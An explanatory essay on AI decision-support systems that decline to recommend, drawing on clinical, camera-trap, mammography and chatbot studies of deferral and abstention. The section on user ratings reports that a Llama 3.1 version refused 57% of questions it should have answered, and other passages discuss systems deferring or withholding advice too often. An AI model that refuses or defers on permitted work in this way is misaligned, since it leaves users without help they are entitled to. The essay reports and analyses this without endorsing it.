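# Responsibility and accountability when an AI declines to recommend

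## What it means for an AI to decline to recommend

An AI system declines to recommend when it helps with a decision but does not name the action the user should take. It may supply an estimate of risk, a summary of the research, or only a notice that the choice is the user's. Such systems are used in hospitals and courtrooms, and general-purpose chatbots sometimes do the same when people ask about a hard choice. It is unclear who benefits. The user may gain more control over the decision, or may just take on more of the work and more of the blame if things go badly.

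### A patient who falls

A doctor has an 84-year-old patient with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that lets clots form in the heart, and a clot that travels to the brain causes a stroke. Blood thinners (anticoagulants) make strokes less likely but bleeding more likely. The patient has fallen four times in the past year, so the doctor worries about bleeding inside her skull. This dilemma is common. According to the clinical review *Anticoagulant use in older persons at risk for falls*, half of people over 80 fall at least once a year, and strokes with atrial fibrillation are often more severe than other strokes.

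The doctor asks an AI system for help. Depending on how its maker set it up, the screen might show:

- "Start apixaban" (a common blood thinner), which is a recommendation.
- A risk score alone: without treatment, a 6% chance of a stroke in the next year.
- A list of the evidence for and against treatment, with no verdict.
- A message that the system defers to the doctor on this case.

The 6% is invented but realistic, since *Thromboembolism in Older Adults* puts the yearly stroke risk above 5% for older people with atrial fibrillation who are at risk of falling. There would also be plenty of evidence to list. In favour of treatment, the same article cites a modelling estimate that such a patient would have to fall 295 times a year before the danger of bleeding around the brain outweighed the protection against stroke. *Risk of major bleeding in recurrent fallers receiving anticoagulation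 for atrial fibrillation* (Regina, Girod and colleagues, 2025) followed 2,154 Swiss patients on blood thinners for a median of three years and found no clear rise in major bleeding among the 180 who fell repeatedly. The adjusted hazard ratio was 1.16 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.82), so a sizeable increase is still possible.

However, 16.7% of the repeated fallers had a bleed from an injury, against 9.2% of the rest. The cohort also included only patients already taking the drug, so it left out those whose doctors had judged them too fragile for it. Wu, Cao and Tang (2026), in *Navigating Anticoagulation Decisions in Atrial Fibrillation and Frailty Comorbidity*, conclude that a history of falls should not automatically rule out treatment, but that the net benefit shrinks as patients grow frailer and may vanish in the frailest, so the decision for this patient is open.

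### Prediction and recommendation

The 6% figure is a prediction, an estimate of what is or will be the case, and does not specify an action. Moving from it to "start apixaban" requires judging whether it would be worse to leave her untreated and see her have a stroke, or to treat her needlessly and perhaps cause a bleed. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, an article about algorithms in bail hearings, calls a recommendation a "normative mapping from prediction to action". Judges can be given a prediction without a recommendation, as they were in Kentucky before a 2011 law added recommendations to the risk categories they already saw.

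The judgment has a simple mathematical form, which McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, set out for any choice between a safe and a risky action. Call the probability of the bad outcome $p$. Taking the risk when the outcome turns out badly costs $c_{II}$, and playing safe when there was no need costs $c_I$. The risky action then has an expected cost of $p \cdot c_{II}$ and the safe action one of $(1-p) \cdot c_I$. These are equal at

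$$p^* = \frac{c_I}{c_I + c_{II}}$$

and above that threshold the safe action is better. In the blood-thinner case the bad outcome is a stroke, leaving her untreated is the risky action, and the danger of bleeding sits inside $c_I$. Assume for simplicity that the drug prevents every stroke. If a stroke is 30 times as bad as needless treatment, the threshold is 1/31, or about 3%, and a patient at 6% should get the drug. If a stroke is only 10 times as bad, the threshold is 1/11, about 9%, and the same patient should not.

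Those ratios are made up, but real ones vary at least as much. *The threshold model revisited* works through a related problem, whether to give blood thinners to people who have had a clot in a vein. To find the risk of another clot above which treatment is worthwhile, it multiplies the bleeding risk from treatment (4.8%) by how bad a bleed is relative to another clot, then divides by the share of clots that treatment prevents (81.2%). If a bleed is three quarters as bad as a clot, the threshold is 4.4%. If the two are equally bad, it is 5.9%. A fairly small difference in values therefore reverses the advice for a patient with a 5% risk. At the far end of the range, for someone who thinks a clot is 22 times worse than a bleed, the threshold falls to 0.3%.

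Doctors and patients also tend to set the threshold differently. Devereaux, Fahey and colleagues (2001), in *Differences between perspectives of physicians and patients on anticoagulation*, interviewed 63 physicians who treated atrial fibrillation and 61 people at high risk of developing it. To get the benefit of warfarin, an older blood thinner, the patients would accept an average of 17.4 extra bleeds per 100 people over two years, and the physicians only 10.3. If 14 extra bleeds were predicted, treatment would therefore meet the average patient's standard but not the average physician's. The answers varied widely within both groups, so the average is a poor guide to what the woman in the consulting room would accept. A recommendation has to use somebody's values, and values that the system's maker fixed in advance may well differ from hers.

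Language models have also disagreed about blood thinners. For *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025) asked six models in the spring of 2025 whether a 72-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation should restart her blood thinner before going home from hospital, two days after doctors had sealed a bleeding ulcer. Three of the models, which are now old, mostly recommended restarting, and the other three, also now old, mostly recommended waiting. Two models gave the opposite of their usual answer in two of five runs, so part of the split was probably noise and not a settled view about which error is worse.

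People can also read an implicit recommendation, an action that was never stated, into a score, a ranking or a selection of facts. McLaughlin and Spiess give the example of a doctor who takes a high risk score as advice to order a test. The order of the evidence list can have a similar effect. The doctor will lean towards treatment if the list begins with the 295 falls, and may lean against it if the list begins with the injury bleeds. Even the deferral message could lead her to think that something about this patient is unusual.

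### Three reasons for declining

A system may withhold a recommendation because of uncertainty about the case. This is usually called abstention, or deferral if the case then goes to a person. McLaughlin and Spiess argue for a neutral "don't know" output where the algorithm's uncertainty about the right decision is greatest. That differs slightly from uncertainty about the facts. An algorithm could estimate a patient's risk at 5% with high confidence and still provide no good basis for advice, because the threshold for treatment is also about 5%.

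Other systems never recommend anything, however clear the case, because their makers designed them only to provide information. Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025), in *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’*, a white paper on AI in British hospitals, describe tools that only present relevant information, tools that add risk scores for the clinician to interpret, and tools that directly recommend a treatment. They argue that the last kind has become the standard model but doesn't have to be.

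Another view is that the choice belongs to the user, regardless of what the system could work out. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) includes a test in which a simulated user asks a chatbot to make an important life decision, promises to act on the answer, and gives reasons, such as stress, why the chatbot should decide. Models score well if they hand the decision back. The main justification is sourcehood, a philosophical term for the extent to which a person is the ultimate source of their own actions. But the paper also assumes that current chatbots should not settle consequential matters in one brief exchange, partly because of concerns about reliability. Better models and longer conversations would weaken the reliability argument but not the one from sourcehood.

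If an AI system displays "this decision is yours", the doctor can't tell why it declined to recommend. It may have too little data on patients who fall, it may show the same message for every patient, or its maker may have instructed it to withhold a confident answer. She should respond differently in each case. Missing data is a reason to order more tests or call a specialist, while a blanket policy gives her no information about this patient.

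### Responsibility and accountability

Suppose the system defers, the doctor decides against the blood thinner, and three months later the patient has a stroke. "Who is responsible?" could then mean several things. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four of them, following the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

Causal responsibility is the broadest kind. An actor has it if they were one cause of what happened, even if not the main one. The doctor has it because of her decision. The system may have it too, if a recommendation would have changed her mind. Porter and colleagues include a system's failure to produce an output (an "omission") among the things that can cause harm. Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position, such as a doctor's duty of care or a manufacturer's duty to assess a high-risk product before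 selling it. Porter and colleagues add that a person should be able to fulfill their role with the support they actually have.

Legal responsibility, or liability, is a duty to pay for or otherwise answer for harm. To prove negligence in a common-law country, a claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and so caused harm of a kind the duty covers. A person is morally responsible only if they could practically have acted otherwise (control) and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences (knowledge). Porter and colleagues assume that software can be a cause and can have tasks, but cannot be liable or morally responsible. Those kinds of responsibility have to fall on people or institutions.

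Different kinds of responsibility need not all fall on the same party. A doctor might be a cause of a patient's stroke and face a lawsuit over it, yet have had little chance to learn what the system's designers knew about its limitations.

Accountability is a separate idea. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a superior. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Consequences need not follow in every case, but they have to be possible, since otherwise the actor is only volunteering information. For the same reason, Bovens does not count transparency as accountability. If the maker published a log of every case in which its software made no recommendation, the log would help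 a forum assess the maker's conduct, but no particular body would have to examine it.

The doctor's hospital, the medical regulator, and perhaps a judge can ask her why the patient went untreated. It is much less certain that anyone can make the software company explain why its product offered no advice.

### The final say and the means to judge

Agency is a person's capacity to form a judgment of their own and act on it. Sturgeon and colleagues define it more broadly, as the capacity to willfully shape one's future by acting in one's environment, but the narrower definition better fits a doctor deciding about someone else's future. A system can damage a person's capacity to judge without damaging their capacity to act, or the reverse. The doctor in the case keeps the final say under all four outputs, including the outright recommendation, but the outputs differ in whether she has the relevant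 facts, some way to check them, and enough time to judge well.

Several recent papers on people working with AI emphasize this gap. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that having the final say over whether to use an AI's output does not by itself give a person control over what it then does. *JudgmentLens* (2026), which studied a tool for making sense of long court judgments, argues that keeping a user "in the loop" achieves little if challenging the AI's interpretation takes too much effort. Its evidence is limited, because the study did not systematically show participants known AI errors and so could not test whether they would catch them. Still, it is useful to consider how much effort it takes to question the risk score. If the doctor cannot see whether the 6% accounts for frailty, she has to redo the work by hand to question it, and on a busy day she probably won't.

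### Two rival claims

The case for withholding a recommendation starts with the doctor having information the system lacks. She may have noticed that the patient is unsteady only in the mornings, or heard the patient say she fears a stroke far more than a bleed. A recommendation can lead the doctor to disregard that information. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of a warning, without enough checking. McLaughlin and Spiess add that a person may follow advice she privately doubts, because being wrong is worse for her after rejecting a recommendation than when she had none. In their model, an algorithm that withholds recommendations in borderline cases can improve decisions even though this discards information. The result is theoretical and requires a human who has something useful to add. Under that condition, withholding protects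 the doctor's independent judgment and leaves the people who will live with the outcome to weigh strokes against bleeds.

The opposing claim is that withholding a recommendation shifts work and blame to the doctor while the system's maker keeps its influence. The doctor must weigh the evidence alone, but the maker has chosen which studies the system lists, in what order, and when it declines to recommend. *Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?* (2026) describes the same pattern in educational software, where defaults, rankings and constraints shape the choices students make. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues more generally that a person can remain responsible for a high-stakes final decision while the system redistributes attention, confidence and responsibility. Both papers rely mainly on conceptual arguments, and neither measures how large the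 effect is when a tool gives no recommendation.

Both sides of the debate over whether an AI should recommend can appeal to the same worry about blame. A liability sink is a person who absorbs legal liability for a system's faults without having real control over them. *Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence* warns that tools that recommend can reduce a doctor to a "sense check" on the machine. Researchers at York therefore propose that tools give only information until product liability law changes. But Lawton and colleagues also report that the clinicians in their study, and the actors who played patients, all expected the clinician to be liable whatever happened. If they are right, removing a recommendation such as "start apixaban" from the screen does not reduce the doctor's liability. It may give her more control over a decision she would have to answer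 for anyway, provided that what replaces the recommendation is something she can check in the time she has.

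## Systems that withhold an answer when they are unsure

Abstaining on hard cases is probably the most defensible way for an AI to decline. In this design, known as selective prediction, the system answers when it is likely to be right and leaves the rest to a person who may do better. Whether this helps depends on how well the system chooses which cases to hand over and how well people then handle them. Researchers have worked on improving the system's choices since at least 1970, but only a few studies have looked at what people do with the cases they get.

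### Chow's rule

Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey of the field, trace the idea to papers that Chow and Hellman published in 1970. Chow's rule compares the cost of answering with the cost of staying silent. Suppose the model's best answer has a probability $q$ of being right, an error costs $C_e$, and an abstention costs $C_r$. Answering then has an expected cost of $(1-q) \cdot C_e$, so the model should abstain when

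$$(1-q) \cdot C_e > C_r, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad q < 1 - \frac{C_r}{C_e}$$

If an error is ten times as bad as an abstention, the model should answer only when it is at least 90% sure. If an error is only twice as bad, the threshold falls to 50%. With two possible answers, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 50%, so a model with that threshold would never abstain.

One kind of error can be worse than the other, as with the 84-year-old patient and the blood thinner. Suppose a needless treatment counts as a loss of 1 and a stroke as a loss of 30, and again that the drug prevents every stroke. At a 6% risk, the expected loss is 1.8 if she is left untreated and 0.94 if she is treated. If handing the case to the doctor counts as a loss of 0.9, the system should defer, as it should for any patient whose risk is between 3% and 10%. If handing it over counts as 0.95,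 that range narrows to about 3.2% to 5%, and the system should recommend treating her.

How often the system abstains depends on the penalty its designer assigns to abstaining, which is hard to estimate. The penalty has to include the doctor's time and the harm from any mistakes she makes after the system abstains. A designer who counts only the doctor's time will set the penalty too low, and the system will hand over too many cases.

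The rule also needs accurate probabilities. Chow assumed complete knowledge of them, but *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that such knowledge is rarely available in real problems. The same paper cites work by Fumera and colleagues in which the rule performed poorly when the estimates were very inaccurate.

Hendrickx and colleagues separate two situations in which a model is likely to be wrong. The first is ambiguity, where patients who look the same in the data have different outcomes. Collecting more records of the same kind won't fix this, because the records may lack the information that distinguishes these patients. The second is novelty, where a patient is unlike anyone in the training data. A model can produce a wrong prediction with high confidence for such a patient, so a system needs a separate check on how unusual the case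 is.

Whether a case is ambiguous or new to the model matters to the person who receives it. A doctor who has only the same chart may do no better than the model on an ambiguous case, but she has an advantage on a new one if she has treated similar patients before.

Every abstaining system trades coverage, the share of cases it answers itself, against its error rate on those cases. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from conservation. Motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti take huge numbers of photographs, about seven in ten of them empty, and someone has to sort out which ones contain an animal. On the images used to tune the system, the AI alone was right 97.2% of the time and a single volunteer 96.1%. Choosing perfectly between the two would have given 99.4%. Deferring more images to people raised the expected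 accuracy, but the team chose to defer 1%, which they estimated would take people at most three hours a month, compared with 302 hours to check every image. The model was 97.8% accurate on the images it kept and 57.7% accurate on those it deferred.

### Comparing the machine with the person

Chow's rule penalizes every abstention equally, but some cases that are hard for a model are easy for a person, while others are hard for both. Learning-to-defer methods try to account for this. According to *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026), Madras and colleagues proposed learning to defer in 2018 as a way to make the human and the AI together more accurate and fairer, and in 2020 Mozannar and Sontag worked out how to train the predictor and the deferral rule jointly.

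*Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) describes and tests a simple version of these systems. The system trains one model to do the task and a second to predict human error, then gives each case to the first model or the human, whichever is more likely to be right. For example, if the first model is 60% likely to be right and a doctor 55%, the system keeps the case, even though it is quite unsure. If the model is 90% likely to be right and the doctor 97%, the system hands the case over.

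Deciding when a system should withhold an answer and leave the case to a person requires data on how people perform on the same cases. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) shows that a calibrated confidence score is not enough. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time when it gives a probability of 70%. That doesn't show whether the doctor tends to be wrong on the same patients, and the decision depends on how the two sets of errors overlap.

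Handing a case to a person can also waste information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) constructs a case where the machine has one relevant fact and the human expert has another. Accuracy is 50% whichever of them decides, while a predictor that used both facts would do better. One response is to hand over the machine's uncertain prediction along with the case. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that the best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones with the prediction fully disclosed. They also found that helping people with predictions added almost nothing beyond what automating the confident cases had already achieved. Most of the studies below instead use a form of selective prediction that hides the uncertain prediction, in case people rely on it too much.

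### One hundred cases

An invented example shows how much depends on the person. A model is given 100 cases. It is 95% accurate on 80 of them and 60% accurate on the other 20, and it can tell the two groups apart.

| Who handles the 20 hard cases | Right on the 80 | Right on the 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 76 | 12 | 88 |
| A person who is 75% accurate | 76 | 15 | 91 |
| The same person at 65% | 76 | 13 | 89 |

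Suppose a system would decide 60% of 20 hard cases correctly. Handing those cases to a person who is 75% accurate gains three correct decisions. If receiving cases this way lowers the person's accuracy to 65%, the gain falls to one. At 60% there is no gain, and the person has still had to work through all 20 cases.

The table also shows why the share of cases a system defers is a poor measure of its quality. That share is 20% in both of the last two rows. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, makes the same criticism and evaluates the human review step together with the model.

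The 75% is probably too high for these 20 if it comes from a test on all kinds of cases, since people and models often make mistakes on the same ones. In the camera-trap study, people who could not see the AI's prediction were right on 66.3% of the images the model got right, but on only 50.5% of those it got wrong, about the same as guessing.

### What 259 clinicians did

Researchers often calculate a figure like the 75% from old records. They collect people's answers and the model's answers separately, then work out what would have happened if the model had passed its doubtful cases to people. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* that this assumes people who learn that an AI has withheld its output will act just as they would without one. Their study, which they have since revised, tests that assumption on clinicians.

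The study recruited 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states, mostly physicians, with some nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each clinician reviewed nine online cases drawn from 45 real patients admitted to a hospital with acute respiratory failure. This condition has three common causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term lung disease). A patient can have any combination of them, or none. For each patient, the clinicians rated the likelihood of all three diagnoses and chose whether to give antibiotics, diuretics or steroids.

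The clinicians assessed the first three cases without AI. For the remaining six, 125 clinicians saw an AI score for every diagnosis. The other 134 saw the same scores, except that where a score was likely to mislead them, the screen instead showed "the model defers to you". Before continuing, these clinicians had to correctly answer a question confirming that a deferral was not an opinion either way and that they should make their own assessment.

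The model was right on 75% of its 135 predictions. The main results concern the 28 predictions it mostly got wrong, on which its average accuracy was 10%.

| On the predictions the AI mostly got wrong | No AI | All predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated without needing it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatment, not treated | 31% | 41% | 42% |
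| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Had the condition, not diagnosed | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Wrong predictions did a lot of harm, and hiding them from clinicians undid part of it. Treatment accuracy rose from 50% to 55%, which is not significantly different from the 62% clinicians achieved without AI. But the mix of errors changed, because needless treatment returned to its level without AI while missed treatment stayed at 42%. That is as high as when clinicians saw the wrong predictions, and significantly above the 31% without AI.

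Missing a needed treatment and giving a needless one are seldom equally bad. If a missed treatment is much worse, a system can hurt patients even when it leaves overall accuracy almost unchanged.

Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations. The clinicians may have taken a deferral to mean that the condition was absent, despite the question they had to answer first. Or the scores still on the screen may have made the other conditions come to mind more easily. If the AI gives a high score for heart failure and nothing for pneumonia, a busy reader will think of heart failure. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because no group had all three scores withheld and none had a score missing without a message.

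Clinicians also found the work slightly harder when the AI withheld some predictions. On a four-point scale, average difficulty was 1.17 without AI, 1.20 with every prediction shown and 1.27 with some withheld. These differences are small, but they are consistent with the idea that declining moves some of the burden onto the person.

Previous experience with decision support tools seemed to help. Among the 78 clinicians who had used one in practice, treatment accuracy fell from 61% without AI to 52% with wrong predictions, and returned to 61% when the AI abstained. Their rate of missed treatments barely changed (35%, 38% and 37%). Among the 181 without such experience, accuracy fell from 64% to 52% and recovered only to 55%, while missed treatments rose from 30% to 43% and stayed there. Clinicians may learn with experience what a deferral means, but this comparison was exploratory and the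 study was too small to test it properly. The experienced group was also older, with higher proportions of men and physicians. In addition, the survey asked about "clinical decision support" tools, which need not involve AI.

How much weight can the main result bear? Several things about the design make it less than conclusive:

- The cases were written vignettes that clinicians read online, for a $50 gift card. On a ward they would feel more pressure to get it right, and could often get another test or a colleague's view.
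- The cases without AI always came first. Tiredness, or anything else that changes over nine cases, could therefore account for part of the rise in missed treatments, which was about equally large in both AI groups. On the predictions the AI mostly got right, however, misses fell slightly in both groups, so tiredness is unlikely to be the whole story.
- The team chose which predictions to hide by looking at the correct answers. They did this deliberately, to separate the human reaction from the quality of the abstention rule. A real system doesn't have the answers, so it would leave some bad predictions on the screen and hide more good ones.
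- The team set the size of the study to detect changes in diagnostic accuracy, and that recovered almost completely. The rise in missed diagnoses, from 39% to 46%, was not statistically significant.

The assumption that people act as if there were no AI was therefore fairly sound for overall accuracy, but less so for treatment, specifically for which mistakes people made.

### Four messages about the same photographs

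The earlier camera-trap study had results more favourable to abstention. Bondi and colleagues showed 198 people recruited online 80 photographs that their system had deferred and asked whether each contained an animal. Every participant saw 20 photographs under each of four conditions: no message, a message that the AI had deferred, the AI's prediction, or both.

People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when told only that the AI had deferred. Averaged across conditions, showing the prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. The team had chosen the photographs so that the model was wrong on exactly half. Seeing the prediction alone raised accuracy by 5.1 points when the model was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when the model was wrong. Participants already tended to agree with the model on the photographs it got right, so correct predictions could change fewer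 answers than wrong ones.

This may not conflict with the recommendation by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky to disclose the prediction. A prediction that is right half the time on a yes-or-no question contains no useful information, so disclosing it could only mislead. But if a model is 70% accurate on the cases it hands over, hiding its prediction withholds useful information.

A deferral message helped people find animals but seemed to make clinicians miss treatments, most likely because the tasks were structured differently. People looking at a photograph had one question to answer, so a deferral suggested only that the photograph was difficult. Bondi and colleagues think people may have responded by concentrating harder, though they did not collect timings that could confirm this. The clinicians had three questions about each patient, and they could easily read a blank next to two scores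 as a "no" to the third question.

The two studies may disagree less than their headline results suggest, partly because their comparisons also differ. In the camera-trap study, the baseline was a photograph with no message, shown to people who knew that an AI was involved and who saw AI messages on other photographs, so it did not measure how people perform without AI. Overall accuracy can also hide a change in the kind of error, as it largely did for the clinicians' diagnoses.

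Bondi and colleagues doubted that their pattern would carry over to other datasets, other uses or people with more expertise. They also gave the survey to two experts on the Serengeti photographs. The deferral message helped both, but its interaction with the prediction was slightly different, and two people are too few to settle much.

### When silence reads as reassurance

Studies of breast screening provide older evidence on how people interpret a machine's output when it flags nothing. Computer-aided detection (CAD) marks areas of a mammogram that might be cancer so that a human reader will look at them again. It can fail by marking the wrong place or by marking nothing.

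*Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) examines how readers of mammograms respond when computer-aided detection (CAD) fails. The study used 60 cases, half of them cancers, and included an unusually large number that the software had missed. Twenty readers saw the cases with the computer's marks, and 19 others later saw the same cases without the marks.

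The effect was largest for cancers on mammograms that the software had left blank. Readers with the computer recalled the patient for further tests in 21% of these decisions, compared with 46% for readers without it. Where the software had marked only the wrong places, the figures were 53% and 66%. The pattern was similar after excluding six cancers that were probably impossible to see on the films. Recall for the remaining cancers on blank mammograms was 33% with the computer and 54% without it.

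The absence of marks also had a benefit, because it made readers more likely to conclude that nothing was there, which is correct for healthy women. When the computer left these women's films unmarked, readers using it were right 94% of the time, against 88% for readers without it. The clinicians' errors shifted in a similar direction when the AI withheld its prediction. Compared with working without AI, they missed more conditions and, in their diagnoses, gave fewer false alarms (21% against 28%, though the difference in false alarms may well be noise).

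Alberdi and colleagues suggest that some readers looked less carefully at unmarked films. Others may have noticed something odd and then dismissed it because the computer had not marked it. They add that this can be rational. The software put about two marks on an average case, most of them false alarms, so a film with no marks was informative. The readers had also used the software in an earlier trial where it missed far fewer cancers, and nobody warned them that it would do worse this time.

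One weakness of the study is that the team did not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they only thought of running the second group after seeing the surprising results of the first. Another is that the test set had far more cancers and software failures than a screening clinic would. But a later paper, *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024), supports the finding on missed cancers, reporting that both missed cancers and false alarms increase when a CAD system fails.

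When the software left a mammogram blank, it had examined the film and found nothing to mark. The blank was therefore also not quite an abstention, and it was reasonable to read it as a weak "no". The message "The model defers to you" is supposed to mean that the model's prediction is being withheld because it may be wrong. If clinicians read this message as a weak "no" too, they are making a mistake that the explicit wording has not prevented.

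### What a deferral can reveal

A deferral is often not neutral, even if people read it correctly. If a system defers much more often on some kinds of case than on others, the deferral is itself evidence about the patient.

Pesenti and colleagues tested three standard deferral methods on the task of spotting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Only 3.2% of the training images showed one. When each method was set to defer 10% of cases to a doctor, it deferred between 38% and 48% of all the collapsed lungs. If collapsed lungs were as common in the test images as in training, they would make up roughly 12% to 16% of the deferred cases, about four or five times their usual share. A doctor would therefore be wrong to take a deferral as evidence that the patient was fine.

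The same bias can distort human judgment in a less obvious way. In a second experiment, 226 people sorted 150 pictures of galaxies that an AI had deferred into smooth and non-smooth ones. Some participants saw an even split, while the others saw a set in which 90% of the pictures belonged to one class. The second group did worse on the common class, unlike airport screeners, who tend to overlook rare weapons. Accuracy on smooth galaxies was 72% with an even split and 62% when 90% of the pictures were smooth.

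Pesenti and colleagues compare this to a multiple-choice exam in which the correct answer is "B" six times in a row. Students start to doubt themselves and change an answer that was right. In the lopsided groups, the longer people had given the same answer, the more likely they were to be wrong when they finally switched. That analysis was exploratory, and the participants were members of the public who got no feedback on their answers. An experienced radiologist may be less affected. Still, the finding is another reason to distrust the 75% in the hundred-case example, since accuracy on a mixed set of cases may not hold on a set that an algorithm has filtered.

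Some evidence, however, favors deferral. In a 2023 experiment by Hemmer and colleagues, which Pesenti and colleagues summarize, people felt more capable and more satisfied when they worked on items an AI had deferred than when they worked on randomly chosen ones. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review, reports that delegation by the AI improved performance and satisfaction whether or not people knew about it. So a handover does not always make people perform worse, and it can apparently improve the work when the cases are well chosen and the person has something to contribute.

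Some remedies take little effort. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling people that the deferred cases may be unevenly distributed, and Jabbour and colleagues suggest formal training in what a deferral means. Neither group tested its suggestion.

### How users rate a system that declines

Makers of AI systems also have to consider whether anyone will want to use a system that abstains. Hendrickx and colleagues list increased trust among the possible benefits of abstaining, because people should trust a system's answers more if it withholds those that are likely to be wrong.

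Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested whether people rate a chatbot's other answers as more accurate when it sometimes refuses to answer, and found that they did not. The 599 participants each rated 18 chatbot responses to general questions on subjects such as health and law. Some responses were correct and some were plausible falsehoods. Depending on the participant's group, the chatbot also never, occasionally or often refused to answer.

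Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, less satisfied with false answers and least satisfied with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. People with a strong need for definite answers were especially negative about systems that refused, and were also worse at telling true answers from false ones.

These are ratings of prepared responses, and nothing was at stake for the participants. A doctor choosing a tool for her hospital would presumably care more about its errors. But many chatbot developers use such ratings to train and compare their models, which gives them a reason to build systems that guess. A system can also refuse too often. Nahar and colleagues cite Llama 3.1, an older open model. One version had the lowest rate of invented answers in a test but refused 57% of the questions it should have answered.

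Giving a reason for a refusal helped a little. Some participants saw only the refusal, while others also learned that the system had too little information or that its information conflicted. These explanations made refusals more satisfying when refusals were infrequent, but not when they were frequent.

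## Tools that give evidence but no verdict

An AI that defers leaves the doctor to decide the hard cases without its help, whereas an information-only tool gives her evidence on every case but never recommends an action. Its defenders hope she will then think about the patient rather than about whether to trust the machine. In several experiments, people who saw evidence without a verdict followed a wrong AI less often than people who saw the verdict. They also tended to benefit less from the AI when it was right, so removing the verdict doesn't always improve decisions overall.

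### Evaluative AI

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, asks the reader to imagine two friends with good judgment. Bluster always announces a decision and then defends it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you have in mind and gives you the evidence for and against it. Most decision-support software resembles Bluster. Miller argues that adding explanations hasn't helped much because people often skip them or fixate on the recommended option. He proposes software that resembles Prudence and calls it evaluative AI.

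The design follows an account of reasoning from the philosopher Charles Peirce. A person notices something puzzling, thinks of possible explanations, looks for evidence for and against each one, settles on one, and revises it if new evidence turns up. Software can help by striking out unlikely explanations and supplying evidence on whichever one the person wants to examine. Miller sketches a screen for diagnosing skin lesions that highlights three of seven possible diagnoses. For basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, it lists the lesion's location, color, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for the diagnosis, and its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of color as evidence against it. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind.

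For the 84-year-old patient who falls, the steps might go like this:

1. The doctor notes the atrial fibrillation and the four falls.
2. The tool offers a short list of options: start a blood thinner, leave her untreated, or look for a treatable cause of the falls before deciding.
3. The doctor leans towards no treatment and selects it. The tool shows the higher rate of injury bleeds among repeated fallers in its favor, and the yearly stroke risk and the 295-falls estimate against it.
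4. She selects the blood thinner and sees the evidence on that too, including the shrinking benefit in frail patients.
5. She and the patient decide, and she comes back to the question if the falls get worse.

Step 3 probably matters most. Miller cites a study of trainee anesthetists in which the best decisions came from those who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better.

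The blood-thinner case is harder for this design than the skin lesion, because enough evidence can settle a diagnosis but not how the patient weighs the risk of a stroke against the risk of a bleed. Miller concedes that evaluative AI does not help determine the values of the people affected by a decision, so the doctor would still have to ask the patient.

Miller recommends the design for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore. He expects it to take more mental effort than a recommendation. He admits that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too.

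### What happens when the verdict disappears

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a tool on these lines. It scores each fact by its "weight of evidence" for a hypothesis:

$$\text{woe}(h \mid x) = \log \frac{P(x \mid h)}{P(x \mid \bar{h})}$$

Here $h$ is the hypothesis, $x$ is the fact, and $\bar{h}$ stands for all the alternatives. A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Suppose some feature is twice as common among untreated patients who go on to have a stroke as among those who don't. Its weight is log 2, about 0.69, and finding the feature raises a 3% risk of stroke to about 5.8%. If several facts are independent, their weights add up.

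In the experiment, 302 members of the public judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence behind it. Another saw the same evidence with the prediction hidden, so its members didn't know which price the evidence referred to. The last group saw the evidence for all three prices and no prediction. The model was wrong on half of the houses.

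| | Prediction with its evidence | The same evidence, prediction hidden | Evidence for every option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Average time for the task | 17.9 min | 18.6 min | 18.1 min |

The Brier score penalizes confident mistakes more than hesitant ones. People who saw the evidence for every option scored slightly but significantly better on this measure than the other two groups, and took no longer.

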